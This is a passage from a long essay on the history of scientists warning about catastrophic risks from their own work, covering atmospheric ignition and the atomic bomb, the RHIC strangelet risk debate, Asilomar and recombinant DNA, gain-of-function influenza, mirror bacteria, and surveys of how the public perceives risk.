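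Compton probably did say something like what Buck reported, however. He lived for three more years and, as far as Kent could find, never corrected the article, which portrayed him as gambling with the human race. When Kent asked Bethe about this through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe changed his explanation, suggesting that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, so Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, may have kept worrying about a problem his colleagues had solved.

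Bethe had become more categorical over the years. Soon after the war, Time magazine quoted him telling the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely." A physicist may use that phrase for something that cannot happen, while an administrator takes it to mean a small probability. Such a misunderstanding would explain Compton's figure, though no document shows that it happened.

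If the figure was a real limit, it still allowed a large risk. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* multiplies it by the 2.3 billion people then alive and gets about 7,000 expected deaths. But Compton at least had a limit, and he claimed he would have kept to it even if that meant losing to Hitler. People who make the race argument usually accept no such limit.

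AI Impacts quotes one of the physicists complaining that the question had got into a document sent to Washington, and that officials kept noticing it and sending it back. AI Impacts is wrong to state that the public heard nothing for many years. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 1946, Bethe (1946) referred to "much public discussion" of the danger. He explained that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, far less than the 20 million he gave for the centre of a star, where the same elements take millions of years to burn.

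In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, and they reached the same conclusion. After Dudley's article, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that igniting the ocean would take both a bomb of 200 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the ocean contains. Livermore's director made this case to the government in Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, a letter that Inside Science describes as classified.

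Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the effort and worry of 1945. That seems right. The physicists deserve credit, because an insider saw a possible catastrophe and told his colleagues at once, and they checked whether it could happen before building anything.

### Warnings inside the secrecy system

Some scientists came to fear the bomb even if it worked as designed, because other countries would build it too. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed to hide his real reason from his colleagues and tell them that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Hirschman's terms this was exit without voice, so anyone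 who counted resignations on principle at Los Alamos would have found none.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat gave his view of why the others had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity, and many planned to debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought it would save American lives, and some who agreed with him feared for their careers. But he believed that people with such scruples were a minority and that most were content to let others decide. This is one man's impression of his former colleagues, forty years later, but it covers the first two steps in the count of warnings. In his account, most saw no problem that was theirs to solve, and some who did see one kept quiet.

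By 1945 the Chicago laboratory had less to do, and its scientists had time to think about the bomb's consequences. A committee led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, finished a report on 11 June. Its members described themselves as a small group aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with an official. Compton wrote in an attached note that the committee had neglected the lives the bomb might save. Within days, a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

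Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and served on Franck's committee, then tried a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender. It warned that the first country to use it might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale." Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed. Szilard sent the petition through official channels by handing it to Compton, who passed it to the army. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, held it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and Truman never saw it. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, the army kept it classified. It never circulated at Los Alamos because Oppenheimer talked Teller out of passing it round.

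Unease about the bomb was more common at the Chicago laboratory than the signatures suggested, though the president heard nothing from the scientists there. In a poll that same month, Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb. Only 23 chose whatever way was militarily most effective. Three would not have used it at all, and the other 124 wanted some kind of demonstration first. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was vague enough to include a limited attack, so the poll does not show that most of the scientists shared Szilard's view.

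Secrecy impeded these warnings in several ways. The law forbade scientists to speak to newspapers or Congress, so every objection had to go up through the people it criticized. Groves also divided the work into compartments, and many employees knew too little about the whole to object to it. Early in the war, the government even classified a paper on shock waves by Bethe and Teller and denied both men access to it, according to Physics Today's *Hans in War and Peace*.

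Physicists had helped to create the secrecy around the bomb. From 1939, Szilard had urged colleagues to withhold fission results so that Germany would not learn from them. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, calls it a misconception that nobody outside classified circles had thought of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. But only an insider could say that the bomb was nearly ready.

### Scientists in public after 1945

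After the bomb became public, the atomic scientists became the largest group of insiders ever to warn about their own work. They formed a federation in November 1945, which by 1948 was called the Federation of American Scientists and had about 2,500 members. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had written much of the Franck Report, helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that December. Members of the federation lobbied Congress against a bill that would have given the army a large part in controlling atomic research, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The law that created the commission also kept weapons data strictly secret.

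The timing is strong evidence that secrecy had been holding people back, but other things changed in the same weeks. The war ended, so an objector no longer seemed to be helping the enemy. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb did, and physicists were suddenly famous, which made officials and reporters willing to listen. Outsiders also spoke up without waiting for the physicists. The National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction* describes how Norman Cousins, a 30-year-old editor, was writing about the fate of the human race in 1945.

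Insiders also objected to the hydrogen bomb, some in secret and some in public. In October 1949 the government's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build it, and most members cited extreme dangers to mankind. The public could not read this advice for more than two decades, and Wellerstein (2026) was still writing about its full text in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*. After Truman announced in January 1950 that the work would go ahead, Bethe (1950) argued publicly against the weapon on moral grounds in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*. He later helped to build it, once it was clear that the design would work and that the Soviet Union could discover it too.

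In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Rotblat was one of its eleven signatories. The manifesto led to a 1957 meeting of 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and Rotblat ran the resulting series of conferences for years. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Sundaram notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023) that Russell and Einstein leaned towards strong world government, while Pugwash grew into a loose network of national groups that each raised their own money.

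### A letter about a collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was built to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In July 1999, as engineers prepared to start it, Scientific American printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, about the danger of black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that disaster was "not plausible," but he also raised a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that Wagner had not mentioned, that the machine might make strangelets. The legal scholar Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), describes how safety questions then spread through the press. Wilczek, an insider, had supplied the most serious version of a scare that an outsider started.

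Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Theorists had suggested that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of such matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly in the wall of the machine, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. In the worst case it would consume the Earth and leave a ball of the same mass, about 100 metres in radius.

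Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, Wilczek among them, to review the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), appeared in October. A catastrophe would have required strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it, called strangelets, to hold together, a collision to produce one, and its stable form to be negatively charged. Theory counted against all four conditions. The hot, violent collisions at RHIC were an especially poor place to make something as cold and fragile as a strangelet.

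They did not want to rely on theory alone, so they turned to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. They estimated that iron nuclei had struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would have become a strangelet itself.

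Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had pointed out a gap in this comparison a month earlier in Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet it makes keeps moving at nearly the speed of light and probably breaks up. But RHIC's two beams meet head-on at equal speed, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

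Dar and colleagues therefore considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and each would eventually destroy its star in something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has only about five supernovae in a thousand years. Allowing strangelets to have added at most half as many again gives an upper limit on how often they form, and so on the danger at RHIC:

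chance per collision < 10⁻¹⁹

collisions in ten years ≈ 2 × 10¹¹

chance of catastrophe < 10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸

Dar and colleagues called 2 in 100 million a "safe and stringent upper bound" on the risk and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

### Kent's 120 deaths

Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the same expected number. Álvaro de Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the two figures. But insurers and safety regulators routinely multiply probabilities by losses, and he gave Kent no reason to treat the end of the world differently.

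The claim about 500 million years was mistaken. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, a run of that length would cause one catastrophe on average, so the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed during it.

Busza and colleagues had made a similar error. In their first version they described Dar's limit as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC." But at that value the collider would produce one dangerous strangelet in ten years, which would be a disaster. They also wrote that two of their weaker limits from the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error," although one of these allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

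Kent guessed how this had happened. If catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have encountered thousands of dangerous strangelets, and its survival rules that out. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have encountered about one on average, with more than a one-in-three chance of encountering none. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size, which would still be far too large.

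After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues issued a second version. They improved the calculation by a factor of ten, which brought the weakest bound to 1 in 100,000 and still allows 60,000 expected deaths. They replaced the reassuring phrases with the statement "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit." They also conceded that strangelets with particularly unlucky properties could invalidate all the limits from astronomy, and relied on theory to make their case. Kent thought the new version was adequate as a scientific correction but poor as a public one. Brookhaven had already used the first version to reassure the press and, as he understood it, to help obtain permission to start. Brookhaven's website still linked to the first version in April 2003.

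Kent proposed a much stricter standard. British rules for nuclear waste capped the yearly risk of killing a handful of people at one in a million. The equivalent limit for killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations count. Critics told him that this ignored the benefits of research and could halt much of it. Others preferred to compare the risk with that of a large asteroid wiping out humanity, which is about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one, but admitted that many thoughtful people disagreed.

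None of this makes RHIC dangerous. The figure of 120 is an upper limit from the astronomical evidence, not an estimate of what would happen. Kent wrote that if current theory was right the risk was "precisely zero," and Johnson makes the same point in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). But Kent did show that respected physicists, writing to reassure the public, could misjudge what their own numbers meant.

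### Whether they were quiet because they were right

The simplest explanation for the physicists' calm is that there was no danger. This fits the ignition question very well. Teller's fear had a definite physical answer, which several groups reached independently, and publicising the fear in 1943 would have alarmed people over nothing and told Germany about the bomb. The explanation fits the collider nearly as well, since physicists there faced no secrecy and some had looked for dangers before anyone asked. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated whether a collider could tip empty space into a different state and destroy everything, and concluded from cosmic rays that it could not.

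RHIC's safe operation is only weak evidence that the checking was good enough, because a machine with a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending the world would almost certainly have run safely too. Busza and colleagues knew of no earlier detailed study of what a dangerous strangelet would do, although theorists had discussed strange matter since the 1980s and Brookhaven was already commissioning the machine. Had it not been for the letter, RHIC might have started without such a study.

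Bomb designers also made serious mistakes. They expected the Bravo test of 1954 to yield six megatons, but it yielded 15, according to a caption in the Bulletin's reprint of Bethe's 1950 article. They had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little, overlooking one of its reactions. The safety margin against igniting the atmosphere was far larger than that error, but in 1945 almost nobody outside the project could have checked this.

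In both cases the people who judged the danger had a stake in the answer. The bomb's designers assessed its danger themselves. Brookhaven's director chose its reviewers, all of whom held grants from the government department that funded the laboratory, and CERN was preparing its own heavy-ion experiment. Kent's work also had CERN's support, so such ties did not dictate anyone's conclusions. He recommended that experts with no stake in an experiment take part in the debate, and that everyone agree on an acceptable risk well before the machine is ready. He had also suggested, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), that a second team attack the case for safety. He took that role himself and found, for example, that a strangelet that lasted long enough to destroy the Earth but decayed within a million years would leave almost no trace among the stars.

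## Three episodes in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror bacteria

Unlike physicists, who could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air, molecular biologists in the early 1970s could not calculate whether a new microbe would start an epidemic. The surest way to find out was to make it, and some of them asked their colleagues to hold off. Biologists later raised similar alarms over altered influenza viruses and, since 2024, over mirror bacteria. The influenza case differs because most of the warnings came from scientists in neighbouring specialties, while the people doing the experiments defended their work.

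### A telephone call to Paul Berg

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry foreign genes into cells. The plan involved recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, and part of it would have put virus genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The fullest account of what followed is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, during the later controversy.

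In June 1971 Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object. He later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition," because one of the agents that laboratories were handling might cause cancer in people. Berg consulted other scientists, and that autumn he postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

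Speaking up was harder for Andrew Lewis, a young and little-known NIH virologist who studied hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus. In August 1971 James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and was director of Cold Spring Harbor, approached him without introducing himself. Watson complained that Lewis had not shared his viruses and listed ways to force him to. Lewis sent samples a month later, but he also pressed NIH to make recipients agree in writing to take precautions. NIH eventually required this, and some researchers broke the agreement.

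Berg also arranged a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 100 scientists attended, and the organisers made no effort to invite the press. Francis Black, a Yale scientist, suggested that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. Watson replied that the dead might be people with no connection to the research. The scientists found no evidence that any of the viruses under discussion caused cancer in humans, and Lewis recalled feeling less worried afterwards.

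### The moratorium of 1974

The alarm spread beyond cancer viruses in June 1973, at a small annual conference on DNA. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish their letter.

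The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for one day in April 1974. Berg recalled the geneticist Norton Zinder saying that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments. In a July letter, they called for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They also asked NIH to write safety guidelines and proposed an international meeting.

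The eleven signatories were clearly insiders. They included Watson, as well as Boyer and Stanford's Stanley Cohen, who had developed the splicing technique together. It is less clear whether they were warning of a catastrophe. The 1973 letter described possible danger to laboratory workers and the public, and people's fears ranged from a few infected technicians to new kinds of plague.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many were dismayed by it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, went further than Berg's group had asked. He sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum in which he promised to stop experiments he was doing and argued for tighter restrictions. One public warning had prompted another, as happens in a warning cascade. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal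 bacteria, wished that the group had made its statement "less pompously." *Nature* had dropped a word from the statement, which made it appear to ban work he had done for years.

### Asilomar, its guests and its critics

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list himself. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries, and nearly all were leading molecular biologists. A few lawyers also spoke. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

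Sixteen reporters attended the Asilomar conference after promising to publish nothing until it ended. AI Impacts counts only 12, but Fredrickson lists all 16 by name, and Berg recalled that reporters made up more than a tenth of the participants, which fits the higher number. AI Impacts suggests that the organisers may have invited them for fear of being accused of a cover-up so soon after the Watergate scandal. Berg thought that the reporters' presence won the public's trust, along with the fact that the warning came from the scientists with most to lose.

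Despite this trust, the public had no vote. On the third day the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an activist group, which argued that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone." The group asked them to keep the moratorium until the public had a larger say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The signatories were themselves bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. Beckwith and Berg agreed that there might be a danger but disagreed about who should decide what to do.

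Others complained that the conference had ignored biological warfare and the genetic alteration of humans. Berg answered that both were far off, while the organisers had three days to deal with experiments that people were about to do. That was a fair reason to leave out human genetics but a poor one to leave out weapons, since the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was already under way.

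The conference replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories, and the participants thought some should not be done at all. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, also argued for "biological containment," the use of microbes so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Only four or five people voted against the final statement. One was Watson, though he had signed the call for a moratorium seven months earlier, and another was Cohen, who objected that he had not seen the final wording. The next day, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

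Fredrickson reports a long public fight after the conference, with town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. The rules did not loosen substantially until the end of 1978. By then specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ.

Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks" but had been right to be prudent when they had no data. By his 2004 account, scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Fredrickson argued that neither this record nor the technology's benefits should count in judging the 1975 decision, because nobody at the conference knew of them. He was right, since counting them would be outcome bias. The precautions should be judged by whether they were reasonable for people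 who could not tell a harmless experiment from a harmful one, and a short pause on two kinds of experiment seems reasonable by that standard.

In 2015 Berg added that committee members had privately believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk," though none of them could say that the risk was zero. He was speaking forty years later, and the safe results since then may have coloured his memory. If he remembered correctly, the best-known warning in biology came from people who did not expect the harm they warned of. They might have said no if an anonymous survey in 1974 had asked biologists whether they expected an accident.

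The guidelines that grew out of Asilomar are still in force. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and lighten the rules for low-risk work.

### The dispute over altered influenza

In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets in neighbouring cages. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Both wanted to learn which changes might let bird flu cause a human pandemic. Kazinform's *Virus experiments risk unleashing global pandemic, study warns* reports that a US biosecurity panel judged the studies too dangerous to publish, partly because terrorists might use them as a recipe. The panel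 later relented, and both papers appeared in 2012.

Influenza laboratories announced a voluntary moratorium in January 2012 and ended it a year later. According to a timeline by the advocacy group Third World Network, NIH reopened its funding for such work the following month. NIH then published a framework for reviewing proposals, but it was not legally binding and did not cover research that others funded. The halt resembled the one in 1974 in form, but the scientists in 1974 stopped before most outsiders knew there was anything to worry about. The influenza laboratories stopped during a public row about work they had already done.

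The dispute resumed in 2014, when Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Alison Galvani of Yale published an analysis arguing that an infected laboratory worker might carry an altered virus out of the laboratory. Lipsitch said that "even a small chance" of a pandemic must weigh heavily, though he did not claim that such an escape would happen. That summer US government laboratories admitted to mishandling anthrax and bird flu, and officials found forgotten samples of smallpox virus in a federal building. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), which included Lipsitch, published a statement drafted at Harvard. The group put the rate of incidents with regulated pathogens in US academic and government laboratories at more than two a week. It said that experiments creating potential pandemic strains "should be curtailed" until someone had measured the risks and benefits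 and looked for safer ways to get the same knowledge, as quoted in RT Magazine's *Scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens*.

A rival group, Scientists for Science, defended the research within weeks. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, its members argued that the results of such work are often unexpected and build up over time, which makes it hard to weigh risks against benefits accurately. The Cambridge group wanted to halt experiments until an assessment was complete, while its opponents doubted that anyone could do a reliable one and used the same uncertainty to defend continuing. Halting seems safer, because a delayed discovery can still be made later but a pandemic can't be undone. The case for it is weaker if no assessment could ever satisfy the research's critics, since a temporary halt would then become a permanent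 ban, which nobody had openly proposed.

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on research intended to create novel potential pandemic pathogens*, called this the right approach until there was a rigorous and credible process for assessing the risk. Some of their allies wanted the money permanently redirected. Charles Stack, a charter member of the Cambridge group, told the government in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014) that the money would do more good spent on watching for new germs in animals and people and on a universal flu vaccine. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review of the riskiest proposals.

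### From a pause to a ban

The rules have since become much stricter. The federal government issued a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to write a tougher one and to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new and more harmful properties. The deadlines passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he was very disappointed.

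In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) finally issued the policy, which bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ spread more easily, widening the range of species it infects, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and re-creating an extinct germ such as the 1918 influenza virus, whose published genome had alarmed Joy and Kurzweil. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and long-standing critic of the influenza work, welcomed the policy and noted that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy does not yet apply to privately funded work.

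The policy also requires researchers to warn of dangers in their own work. Lead researchers must state in writing whether a proposed project might be dangerous. If work under way may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must halt it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report a danger can lose federal funding for up to five years. Reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. But because reporting a problem halts their own experiments, the rules also give scientists a reason to overlook one.

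Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter controls, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy's vague wording could make it anything from "too permissive to too restrictive." Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology objected that it would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

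The suspensions of 2025 give these complaints some support. A Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 projects still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that doctors can treat. The Cambridge group had asked for a halt to one narrow kind of experiment while experts assessed it. Twelve years later the government issued a ban whose scope was unclear. Scientists who expect governments to stretch a warning this way have a reason to keep their worries inside the profession.

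### A warning about an organism that does not exist

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and no laboratory has yet assembled even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

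In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024), published in Science, warned that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. A 299-page technical report gave the reasoning. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking them. Mirror bacteria could then multiply in soil and water and keep causing fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 signatories, told Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times that the consequences "could be globally disastrous." This was a warning of catastrophe, whereas the 1974 letter was not clearly one.

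The other signatories included a second Nobel laureate, Gregory Winter, and specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and biosecurity. Thomas Inglesby, who had defended the influenza funding pause with Lipsitch, also signed. The most telling signatories had wanted to make mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working on a mirror cell until she "changed track" in 2023, Common Dreams reported. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* adds that the biochemist Michael Kay had also hoped to help create mirror organisms, and that the signatories included recipients of a 2019 government grant of $3 million to design and build mirror cells.

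The signatories gave up an ambition and perhaps future grants, but not their livelihoods. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024) put the ability to create mirror bacteria at least a decade away. The signatories wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these may make long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce. They could also keep building ordinary artificial cells, which Adamala and Glass describe as their field's work in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*.

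The evidence for the danger is indirect, since nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. Asimov Press noted that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that a mirror bacterium would also be at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. British government advisers have pointed out that the reversed molecules that hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* in the Russian-language KZ24. These doubts make disaster less likely by an unknown amount, but the signatories' case does not depend on disaster being likely. Drug companies can make mirror molecules by chemical synthesis, so the world loses little by never making the whole organism.

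After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two signatories, describing the statement later in Think Global Health, wrote that to their knowledge all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. They announced further conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and KZ24 reports that the Singapore meeting took place on 28 September 2026.

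Governments have moved more slowly. The United States now denies federal money to anyone creating mirror organisms, but only in a footnote to the policy that NIH announced on 28 July 2026. Three days later, the research organisation RAND published *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which still described governments as having no stated policy and the subject as little known outside specialist circles. Another RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that some scientists may go ahead anyway, because they reject the warnings or think they can control the organism. It recommends working with China in particular, since the first mirror organism created anywhere might be impossible to contain. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

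### Why biologists found it easier to speak

Timing helped Berg's group to give their warning in 1974, because they could name the experiments that worried them and few careers yet depended on those experiments. The same is true of mirror bacteria. By contrast, Fouchier and Kawaoka ran established programmes and would have lost work in progress if they had halted. Being early is not enough, though. Turing and Wiener raised their worries about intelligent machines far earlier, when there was no particular experiment to postpone.

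Little private money was at stake either. The scientists of 1974 worked mostly in universities and public institutes, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big company based on gene splicing, until 1976. Berg thought in 2004 that another Asilomar would fail on questions such as embryonic stem cells, partly because economic interests had grown and partly because people disagreed about ethics more than about safety. But the influenza laboratories also relied largely on public money and still fought hard, so grants, reputation and belief in the value of their work can be enough to make scientists fight.

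A narrow remedy makes a warning easier to support. Most biologists could continue their research in 1974, as makers of mirror molecules can now, whereas Joy asked people to give up whole lines of inquiry. The Cambridge group's request was also narrow, but nearly all of the burden fell on a few laboratories, which had strong reason to resist it. Lipsitch and most of his allies gave up little by making the request.

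Scientists' wish to avoid outside rules is easiest to document at Asilomar. Berg wrote that the participants had a stake in the science moving forward and "not in leaving the rules" to others. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told them about negligence lawsuits and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson describes them uniting after hearing the lawyers, determined to show that scientists could finish what they had begun. The wish to avoid outside rules explains why a quarrelsome conference reached agreement on its last morning, but not why Pollack telephoned Berg in 1971, when nobody was proposing any regulation.

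The warning only partly kept politicians out. It led to years of hearings and local battles, and some scientists came to see the public debate as a greater threat than the microbes. Berg counted the warning a success in the end, because Congress never passed a restrictive law. The two signatories writing in Think Global Health, by contrast, ask for public policy. They argue that "scientific self-restraint is not enough", because a profession's promise not to build mirror bacteria would not bind a terrorist group or a secret state programme.

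## Surveys of the public

The biologists who want laws against mirror bacteria will have to persuade people who judge danger differently from scientists. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein measured that difference in the 1970s. Their work helps explain why a technology can frighten the public while experts stay calm.

### Dread and death tolls

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic and his colleagues gave people a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Each person ranked them from least to most risky, gave the least risky item a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so an item judged twenty times as risky scored 200. The lay participants were students, members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation) and members of a business club. Professional risk assessors did the same exercise.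 The samples were small, with 15 experts and 25 to 40 people in each lay group.

The psychologists found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' scores matched these estimates so closely that the experts apparently took "risk" to mean deaths per year. Lay people's scores matched the estimates only moderately. The students and the League members rated nuclear power the riskiest item, while the experts thought it much less risky.

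Many lay people were thinking about the worst case. Slovic's team asked how many times more deaths each item would cause in a disastrous year than in an average one. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter implied at least 100,000. An official study had estimated that the worst credible reactor accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, and put the odds against it happening in the next year at about two million to one. That figure left out later deaths from cancer, which respondents may have counted, so this may explain part of the gap.

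All the groups also rated each item on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk by choice, how familiar it is and whether they dread it. Lay people's risk scores rose with dread and with the likelihood that an accident would be fatal. Those two qualities, combined with people's guesses at deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the scores of the students and League members almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores. Unfamiliarity also had an influence, and people rated nuclear power as unfamiliar, but dread was the stronger influence in Slovic's later studies.

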